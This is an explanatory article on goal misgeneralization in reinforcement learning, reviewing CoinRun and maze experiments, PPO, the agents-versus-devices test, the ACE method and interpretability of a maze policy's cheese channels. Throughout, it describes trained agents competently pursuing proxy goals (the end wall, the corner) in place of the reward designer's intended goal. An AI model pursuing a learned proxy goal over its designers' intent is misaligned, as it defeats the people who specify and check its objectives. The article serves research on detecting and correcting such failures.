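# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning: how training distributions shape the goals an agent learns

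## Reward, cues and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase these numbers. The intended goal is whatever the reward function rewards. In training, the goal usually appears with other features, such as a colour, a place, a wall behind it or a tool that helps to get it. Each of these is a cue, and an agent may earn full reward by following the cue alone. The link between a cue and reward is a spurious correlation if it holds in training and fails elsewhere. Researchers study such links by controlling how often and where rewarded objects appear in training (the training distribution), then separating the cues and observing where the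 agent goes.

### How reward changes a policy

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses an agent that moves through a maze of 8 by 8 cells containing one object, such as a red cross. The agent receives the maze as an image and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1, and every other move gives −0.1. Each attempt, called an episode, takes place in a new maze and ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 moves. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each move, given an image. The return is the total reward of an episode. An agent that reaches the object on its tenth move has a return of 0.1 (nine moves at −0.1, then +1), and one that reaches it on its twentieth has a return of −0.9. Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly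 below 1.

The policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. Brown and Young do this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and which has become one of the most popular methods of its kind. PPO is a policy gradient method. It lets the agent act for a while, records every step, and moves the weights in the direction

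ĝ = average over recorded steps of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × Â ]

where s is the situation, a is the action the agent took in it, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the change of weights that makes the action more likely. The factor Â, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual result from that situation. If Â is positive, the action becomes more likely; if it is negative, less likely.

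The agent has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates the usual result. The critic's estimate, V(s), is a prediction of the reward still to come. It learns by reducing the squared error between this prediction and a target computed from the rewards that followed. For a single step, the advantage is roughly r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward on that step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is a discount factor close to 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 before the agent steps right and 0.8 afterward. The advantage is about +0.2, so stepping right becomes more likely in similar situations, even though the agent has not yet received a reward. PPO adds up such differences over later steps, giving later ones less weight, so a reward at the end of an episode also reinforces moves made well before it.

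PPO modifies older policy gradient methods to discourage large changes to the policy. It reuses each batch of experience for several rounds of updates, but the objective is clipped so that there is no further benefit to moving an action's probability more than, say, 20% from its old value. If an action had probability 0.5, raising it past 0.6 in that batch doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

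The formula contains situations, actions and rewards, but no goal. When an action is rewarded, the update makes it more likely in that situation and in others the network treats as similar. The reward function does not determine which features of the image make two situations similar.

### A coin beside a wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The reward function itself was sound, since it rewarded the agent only for touching the coin.

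A second designer might instead give a reward of 10 for touching the wall. If we assume for simplicity that an agent touches the coin and the wall on the same step, both designers give the same rewards at the same times, so the advantages and weight updates are also the same. Two agents that started with the same weights and random numbers would end up as exact copies, even though we would describe one as trained to get the coin and the other as trained to reach the wall. Reaching the wall is a proxy goal here, meaning a goal that differs from the intended one but earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. Longer training on the same levels would not help, because the agent would never achieve one goal without the other.

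That experience would be a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along, off the path to the wall. An agent heading for the coin earns 10 there, and an agent heading for the wall earns nothing. A level like this, where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal, is a distinguishing level. Separating the two cues on the screen is not enough. If the coin lies a few steps short of the wall on the only path, an agent heading for the wall collects it in passing and loses no reward. An agent can also learn the proxy goal when distinguishing levels are present but rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse whose cheese usually lies in the corner of a maze. If other layouts are rare enough, a mouse that always runs to the corner is close to optimal by the usual measure of training.

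### What varied levels do and do not separate

An obvious remedy is to train on many different levels. CoinRun belongs to a collection of 16 games made for that purpose, the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The games use procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each level from random choices, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

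The Procgen benchmark was created out of concern that agents were memorising their training levels. In a game with fixed levels, an agent can score well by repeating a sequence of moves. Cobbe and colleagues showed this by training agents on levels in a fixed order, starting each episode from the first level. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels still overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

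But a level generator only breaks the correlation between reward and the features it varies. In CoinRun it varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, and always puts the coin at the far right. In Ninja, another of the games, the rewarded mushroom is always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, ten times the number Cobbe and colleagues had found necessary, for 200 million steps. An agent could not have completed these levels by memorising a route, but the coin was beside the wall in every one.

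### Goal misgeneralization

Such training can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The new setting is out of distribution, meaning that it was absent from training or appeared only very rarely.

An agent can fail in a new situation because it loses competence or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they leave the view alone but swap in a partner that visits the spheres in the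 wrong order, the agent follows the partner skilfully around the obstacles. It collects one penalty after another, even though it observes its own reward and would have earned about zero by standing still. The competent failure is worse here, and Langosco and colleagues expect this to be true in general, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach bad situations that an incompetent one never would.

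Goal misgeneralization differs from the problem of a wrongly written reward function, where the agent scores well on the function while doing something the designer did not want. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in the new setting, even on the reward function it was trained on. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two problems by running the agent in the new setting and computing its return under the original reward function.

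The two 2022 papers distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure in slightly different ways. For goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues require low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at least after a little further tuning. Under their narrower definition, an agent that runs expertly to the wall but could never have climbed to the ledge where the coin now sits shows a capability failure.

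### Telling which goal an agent has

Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with an agent's behaviour if the agent performs that task well. This does not imply that the agent represents the goal internally or desires it.

The simplest method is to separate the cues and count how often the agent goes to each. Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes, and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs. They fitted a single score per object to some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had something like a stable ranking of the objects, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarding objects in training.

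Counting has a weakness, which is that a path may fit several goals or none. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a calculation to address this. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by physical mechanism and others by beliefs and desires, depending on which predicts better. Newton's laws already give the path of a falling stone, so it doesn't help to say that the stone wants to reach the ground. But saying that a strong Go program "wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

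Their test compares two models of a path through a grid. The agent model supposes that the system has some goal square and usually takes a best move towards it, with occasional errors. The device model supposes a fixed rule that maps what is directly in front of the system, and its last move, to the next move. Each model averages over many possible goals or many possible rules. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

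P(agent | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev)

where p_agt and p_dev are the probabilities that the two models assign to the path. A system that turns whenever it meets a wall may look as if it wanted to avoid walls, yet the calculation classes it as a device, because a short rule predicts its path much better than any of the available goals. A system that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 still came out as an agent.

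Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition on this test. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its paths. They tried the definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Agent model | Device model | P(agent) |
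|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders at random unless it meets its memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the agent that goes to the old place, the gap of 15.9 makes the path about eight million times more probable under the agent model. The test clearly separates this case from lost competence but not from success, which also receives 0.9999, so the definition also requires low reward. These results check the arithmetic more than they reveal anything about trained networks, since the researchers scripted all four kinds of path. Langosco and colleagues concede that in large environments it is hard to say which goals to consider and that the computation soon becomes intractable. The result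 also depends on which rules count as devices. Here the devices use information from only one square ahead, and a richer class of rules would explain more paths.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no verdict. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it is optimising a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it moves towards the cheese eight times in ten, and 0.69 if it always does. Any measure of this kind still needs levels where the coin and the wall are in different places, because when they coincide, both goals predict the same moves and get the same score.

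Behaviour can also mislead because an agent may pursue the right goal with a mistaken idea of where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore supplements behavioural tests in grid worlds with an attempt to decode the model's map of the grid from its internal activations.

### Two conditions for the failure

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can occur. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. An agent trained without enough diversity memorises moves and fails in new levels. The proxy is necessary because any other goal that earns high reward in training must correlate with the intended one there, so if no such proxy exists, a successful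 agent can only have learned the intended goal. Varied obstacles give the agent its skill, but varied coin positions would remove the correlation between the proxy and the intended goal.

Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the same network's weights can do equally well in training and lead to different behaviour afterwards. Which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends towards before it has seen any data) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to pick up the proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it relies on simpler features or because it yields reward more often along the way. In their experiments, the same misplaced goal appeared across several random seeds,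 which suggests that inductive bias mattered more than chance.

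## CoinRun: a coin that is always at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with new levels, before anyone used it to study goals. It is a platform game in the style of Sonic, but much simpler. The agent controls a character that dies immediately if it hits an obstacle. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

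The designers made the game easy on purpose, and existing algorithms learn to play it almost perfectly given enough levels and training. This makes it useful for studying goals, because when an agent that can finish nearly any level runs past a coin, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version of the game on its hard setting. Their agent saw only the current image and had no memory of earlier ones. To test the agent, they moved the coin from its usual place beside the end wall to a random place the agent could reach, without any further training.

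In the new levels, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment (*CoinRun*, 2023). Their agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin still in plain view. Taking the coin had ended every successful training level, so the agent had never reached the wall without finding a coin there.

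### Coins taken by accident

An agent that runs from left to right crosses most of the level, so a randomly placed coin will often be in its way. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of coins an agent collects until we know how many it would collect without aiming for them.

Langosco and colleagues estimated this base rate by computing how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, which gives the miss rate of an agent that ignores the coin completely. Their own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the coin may have kept some influence on where the agent went.

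Shah and colleagues found no such influence when they replicated the experiment. They had a trained agent play the randomised levels with a visible coin and again with an invisible one, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly identical. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so both results may be correct. They also published videos of their agent passing the coin, but the averages are better evidence because the videos are, by their own description, cherry-picked.

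Armstrong and colleagues chose another baseline, a simple policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It took the coin in 55.50% of randomised levels, while their trained agent took it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. With that many levels, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the 3.63-point gap. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins, and they think this could account for the whole gap. Making the coin invisible is a better control because it removes only the sight of the coin and leaves the agent's skill unchanged. The percentages are also hard to compare across papers. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs a good deal from the earlier one, and one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the baselines were different.

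Recent measurements on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end, are another reason for caution. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested an agent that pressed buttons at random on the easy setting. It averaged 3.28 points out of 10, so it took the coin in about a third of the levels. Agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 5.72 on new levels when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they averaged 3.57, which was not distinguishable from random play.

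A likely reason, according to Keshari, is that an agent that always takes its most probable action can repeat a failing movement forever, while random variation would eventually free it. These agents had one twenty-fifth as much training as those of Langosco and colleagues, and the experiment did not test their goals. But the same problem could affect a test with randomised coins. An agent stuck at the end wall might sometimes wander back to the coin if it samples its actions from its policy, but might never do so if it always takes the most probable one. Two experiments can therefore produce different miss rates for agents with the same policy.

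### How often the coin moves, and how far

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents on levels in which the coin was sometimes away from the end. If α is the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, the coin's position follows the mixture

P_train = (1 − α) × P_end + α × P_random

When α, the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, is 0, the setup is the same as in the original experiment. Raising α to just 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger values reduced it further.

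They plotted two failure rates for each agent. The rate of goal misgeneralization is the share of levels with randomly placed coins in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. The rate of capability failure is the share of levels like those it was trained on in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. The second rate is necessary because a clumsy agent could have a low rate of goal misgeneralization. An agent that died halfway through every level, for example, would have a rate of zero because it would never reach the end. The two rates cannot be added up to give the agent's share of failures because they come from different sets of levels.

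2% may seem surprisingly little, especially since some of these levels are not distinguishing levels because the coin lies on the way to the wall. Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent missed about 41% of randomly placed coins. If the share is similar here, a right-running agent would lose reward in only about 0.8% of training levels. Its average reward would fall by about 0.08 points out of 10, which a designer watching the training curve could easily overlook.

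But in the other levels, an agent that heads for the coin does just as well as one that heads for the wall, so even a small number of distinguishing levels can be enough to teach the agent to head for the coin. Because of the game's time limit, these levels may also make up more of the agent's experience than their number suggests. In one episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, the agent is at the end wall after about 35 steps. Suppose that an ordinary level takes 40 steps, while an agent stuck at the wall without a coin uses all 1,000. Then 8 such levels in every 1,000 would supply about 8,000 of 48,000 steps, or a sixth of the agent's experience. This rough calculation suggests that the 2% figure depends on CoinRun's time limit and should not be applied to other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later looked for such thresholds in mazes and in a game with keys.

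Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. They set how far from the end of the level the coin could be, chose a horizontal position within that range, and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. They trained agents with ten random seeds and tested them on new levels, with coins placed across various ranges. An agent trained only with coins in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

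Randomizing the coin's position over only the last 20% of the level moved it away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels. The researchers chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, all equally likely, so this range had three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | How often the coin's place was random | How far from the end the coin could lie |
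| Change that helped | Random place in 2% of levels | Any place in the last 20% of the level |
| Levels with the coin away from the end | At most 2% | About two thirds |
| Where coins could lie in training | Anywhere | Last fifth only |
| Training algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |

The agent's success in the frequency experiment shows that training can pick up a rare signal, since the agent sees coins in all parts of the level, but rarely. In the range experiment, the agent often sees the coin away from the wall but never in the first four fifths of the level, so its success there shows that what it learned carries over to new places.

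When the coin was always in the last fifth of the level, an agent could have earned full reward by running there and only then looking for the coin. This new proxy goal would fail whenever the coin was near the start. The agent evidently did not learn it, which suggests that heading for a coin wherever it appears was easier to learn than a two-stage rule. This may be specific to CoinRun, since in mazes with cheese near a corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the range of cheese positions was quite large. Neither CoinRun experiment tests small changes in both how far the coin moves and how often it moves, such as moving it within the last fifth of the level in only 2% of cases.

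### What the critic predicts and what the actor does

The randomised levels show that the original agent was not heading for the coin, but they don't show what it was heading for. Running to the right and running to the end wall look the same in any level with a wall at its right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and the critic to distinguish between the two.

They first collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin had no significant effect at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the surroundings in which the coin used to appear, not from the coin itself.

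The researchers also mapped how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the critic's value estimate. The end wall affected the estimate at least as much as the coin did. This evidence is weaker because such maps are hard to interpret. For example, in some of them a buzzsaw, which kills the character, seemed to raise the estimate. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

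The researchers tested the actor on levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the actor were pursuing what the critic valued most, the agent would stop at the wall or return after passing it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In the episode they plot, the critic's value estimate is highest when the agent is just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training.

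This is possible because the critic only guides the actor's training, and the actor runs without it afterwards. The two also learn different tasks. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come, which depends on how near the end is and how many dangers remain. A wall on the right is an excellent sign that the character has survived the level. The actor only has to choose a good next move, which in CoinRun usually means getting further right. It never had to learn to stop at the wall, since the wall was solid and the coin ended the level. Langosco and colleagues similarly attribute the disagreement to a difference between the inductive biases of the actor and the critic.

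It can therefore be misleading to speak of "the" goal of an agent. The reward function gave reward for reaching the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor moved right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". An engineer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly expected this agent to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an actor could still pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned to predict reward correctly everywhere.

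A claim about an agent's goal also depends on which tests the agent has been through. In the training levels, the agent's behaviour fits all three goals. Moving the coin rules out the first, and the permeable wall rules out the second. That leaves "move right", which further tests might refine. The agent might be pursuing a place further to the right, or it might have a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. Levels in which the only way right begins with a long detour to the left would help to distinguish these possibilities. An agent with a goal somewhere to the right should take the detour, if it has the skill, and an agent with only the habit should get stuck.

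### Recovering the coin without new rewards

Training on randomised levels works, but a designer must supply the correct reward in them. Armstrong and colleagues developed the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to avoid this requirement. It uses test levels in which the agent receives no reward.

The agent first trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these images with those from training, for which the rewards are known, and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded taking the coin. A person looks at a high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the correct candidate. Finally, the agent trains for 100,000 steps on randomised levels with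 the chosen candidate as its reward.

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and gave few details of how it forms the candidates. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They start from the case where two features always occur together in the labelled data, which they call a complete spurious correlation. As with the coin and the wall, more data of the same kind cannot show which feature is meant. But if some new, unlabelled data contains examples of one feature without the other, a program can at least identify the alternatives.

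To do this, ACE trains two classifiers together. Both must give the right answers on the labelled data, and they must disagree on part of the unlabelled data. Suppose that each classifier looks at an image x and gives a probability that it earns a reward, with 1 standing for "reward" and 0 for "no reward". The program finds the k images for which the product

p₁(0 | x) × p₂(1 | x)

is largest. These are the images on which the first classifier is already leaning most towards "no reward" and the second towards "reward". It trains the two classifiers to give these answers more confidently, by reducing

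−log p₁(0 | x) − log p₂(1 | x)

averaged over the k images. It does the same with the roles reversed, for the images on which the classifiers lean the other way.

For example, suppose the first classifier gives an image a 0.3 chance of reward and the second gives it 0.6. The product for the first predicting no reward and the second predicting reward is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the reverse. If 0.42 is among the k highest values, training pushes the first classifier towards 0 and the second towards 1. This increases small differences between the classifiers until they represent different concepts. In CoinRun, the classifiers could come to disagree on images such as a coin on a ledge or an end wall without a coin.

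The number k depends on an assumption about how often the two concepts disagree in the new data, which Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled images and an assumed minimum of 10%, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, k would be 50. They tested the effect of this assumption on six sets of images and texts. With an assumed minimum of 10%, ACE did better than the competing methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. ACE can therefore separate the concepts without labels, but it works best with a reasonable guess of the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate from how well the classifiers fit held-out data, which also requires no labels.

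In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on levels with randomly placed coins. The "prudent" agent received no human help and pursued the average of the two candidate rewards.

| Agent | Coins taken | Gain over the baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
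| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The ACE agent's behaviour suggests that its goal had changed. In a level where the standard agent stayed at the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, with monsters near the coin, the standard agent got stuck on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

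Armstrong and colleagues describe the improvement as more than fourfold because the gain over the baseline rose from 3.63 to 16.20 points. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent, and it still missed more than a quarter of them. None of the four agents trained on randomised levels with the true reward, so we can't tell how many of the missed coins such an agent would have taken. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is therefore too strong for a result from one game with one pair of cues.

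The result also depends heavily on one human choice. ACE produced two candidate goals but no way to tell which one the designer meant, and the prudent agent, which had to pursue both, gained much less. A person can choose correctly only if the intended goal is among the candidates and is recognisable from a picture. This is easy with a coin and a wall, but it may be harder with goals that depend on a long sequence of events. The later tests by Daniels and colleagues do not settle this, because they used classifiers rather than agents that act.

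Like training with 2% randomised coins, ACE needs levels in which the coin is not at the wall. Its advantage is that it doesn't need rewards in these levels, and 50 of them were enough to form the candidates.

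## The maze: cheese that is always near one corner

In CoinRun, every goal that fitted the agent's training lay to the right. In a maze, a place and an object can lie along different routes, so we can see which one an agent heads for. Langosco and colleagues used the maze game from the Procgen Benchmark, in which a mouse starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which also ends the episode. The original game puts the cheese anywhere in the maze, but they put it in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

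This result is much the same as in CoinRun, with a corner instead of a wall. The next experiment is more informative because it gradually weakened the link between the corner and the reward.

### From one square to a region

The researchers trained a series of agents with the cheese on a random open square within a region at the top right, which ranged from 1 by 1 squares for the first agent to 16 by 16 for the last. They then tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but the improvement was gradual, and the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. A full-sized maze measures 25 by 25 squares, so a 16 by 16 region covers only 41% of it. Many of the mazes are smaller, and a 15 by 15 region can cover them completely, but the network trained with that region still sometimes goes to the corner instead of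 the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner is an imperfect proxy whenever the region is larger than one square. The maze generator opens every second square in each direction and then removes about half of the walls between neighbouring open squares. In a 5 by 5 region, this leaves about 15 squares where the cheese can lie, so it lies in the corner itself in only about one level in 15. A mouse that walked to the corner of a large maze and stopped there would also collect any cheese on its way. But if its route crossed only five of the region's open squares, it would miss the cheese about two times in three.

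"Go to the corner" is therefore no longer a proxy goal in the sense used so far, because it earns much less than the intended goal in training. Going to the top-right region and then looking for the cheese still earns full reward. CoinRun agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level did not learn a two-stage rule like this. In the maze, the 5 by 5 cheese region also spans a fifth of the width and height, but location kept much of its influence on the agent. The experiments used different games, training algorithms and networks, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

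The sweep also changes two things at once, because a larger region has more possible positions for the cheese and spreads them further from the corner. Training an agent with 25 possible positions scattered over the whole maze would help separate the two. If that agent reliably went to the cheese, it would show that the spread of the positions matters more than their number.

### The square where the routes part

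In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what determines the choice made by the agent trained with the 5 by 5 region. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) had published some of these results seven months earlier in a post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. The agent receives an image of the whole maze, has no memory, and can move in one of four directions or stay put.

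Lack of training or capacity probably doesn't explain the agent's failures. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer.

The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The mouse's routes from its starting square to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and an observer cannot tell from the mouse's path which goal it is pursuing.

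They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. So this agent usually pursues cheese, even where it never found any in training. The agents trained with the smallest regions, 1 by 1 and 2 by 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

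### Predicting the choice

From videos, the researchers had the impression that the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was near the mouse or near the corner. To test this, they measured distance in two ways, in steps along the corridors and in a straight line. They applied both measures to five pairs of places, such as the cheese and the decision square, and added the length of the cheese's coordinate vector as an eleventh variable. They used logistic regression, which models the probability p of reaching the cheese as

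log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the distances and the fitting procedure chooses the b's. A negative b means that a greater distance makes the cheese less likely. Six of the eleven variables, each used alone, predicted the outcome in new mazes better than always guessing "cheese".

| Distance used as the only predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Cheese to training region, straight line | 77.5% |
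| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to training region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to corner square, steps | 73.2% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

All six variables had negative coefficients, as expected. But the variables overlap heavily, which can make the coefficients misleading. To measure the overlap, Mini and colleagues computed each variable's variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other variables account for. Values above 4 are a warning sign. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square had a factor of 108, so the other five distances account for about 99% of its variation.

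This overlap had already produced one misleading result. The last of the four predictors in the earlier post was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse appeared more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite and said they were confused. One reader suggested that a long walk to the corner might make the corner less attractive. But the coefficient became negative when the distance was the only predictor, and in the later analysis the distance alone predicted the mouse's choice less accurately than always guessing "cheese" (70.8%). After another reader warned about the overlap, the researchers re-examined the variable and concluded that the positive coefficient was a statistical artefact.

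Three predictors kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Together they predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. Accuracy falls to 75.9% without the first, but only to 81.9% without the second or 81.7% without the third. The second and third have a correlation of 0.886, so each can largely substitute for the other. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its moves at random from the policy's probabilities.

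The evidence for the third predictor is the weakest. In a second set of 10,000 runs, some of the regressions were no less accurate without it. The researchers also tested the effect of the number of steps by editing mazes. When they lengthened the corridor to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. They looked at this first move because a longer route also gives the mouse more chances to go astray afterwards.

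The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is easy to see in individual mazes. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour to reach cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

### What kind of goal this is

These results are hard to square with a simple account in which the agent gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts each by the time it takes to get there. Such an agent would choose the cheese whenever

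γᵐ × V_cheese > γⁿ × V_corner

where m and n are the numbers of steps to the cheese and to the corner. Straight-line distances don't appear in this formula, so two mazes with the same step counts should lead to the same choice. But the strongest predictor is a straight-line distance. The researchers conclude that the agent pursues several goals, and that features of the maze determine which one prevails. Shard theory, which guided their project, describes this as a cheese shard that is more active in situations resembling those in which the agent found cheese.

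A more flexible account with fixed values may still work. The researchers suggested one in which the agent values being near the corner at every step, gives the cheese a constant value, and does not anticipate that reaching the cheese ends the episode. This might explain the effects of both the number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner. They doubted that this account would fit the data in detail, but they did not test it.

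In the discussion below the post, Turner argued that this result conflicts with a common description of training, in which training selects the goals that earn the most reward and inductive bias decides only between goals that tie. Going to the corner does not earn the most reward when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, so by that description the agent should not have learned to do it. Another participant replied that hardly anyone holds such a strict view, because it would imply that networks memorise their training data.

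Turner's argument is convincing against the idea that the agent learned a single goal, "reach the corner", but less convincing against the idea that training selects whole policies by their reward. The agent's complete policy reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a tendency to go to the corner did little harm in training because it brought the mouse close to the cheese. Training rewards or penalises the moves that result from all of the agent's tendencies together, so a tendency that would earn little reward on its own can persist if another one corrects it in time.

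### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network that respond to the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese moves. The researchers looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that track the cheese in this way.

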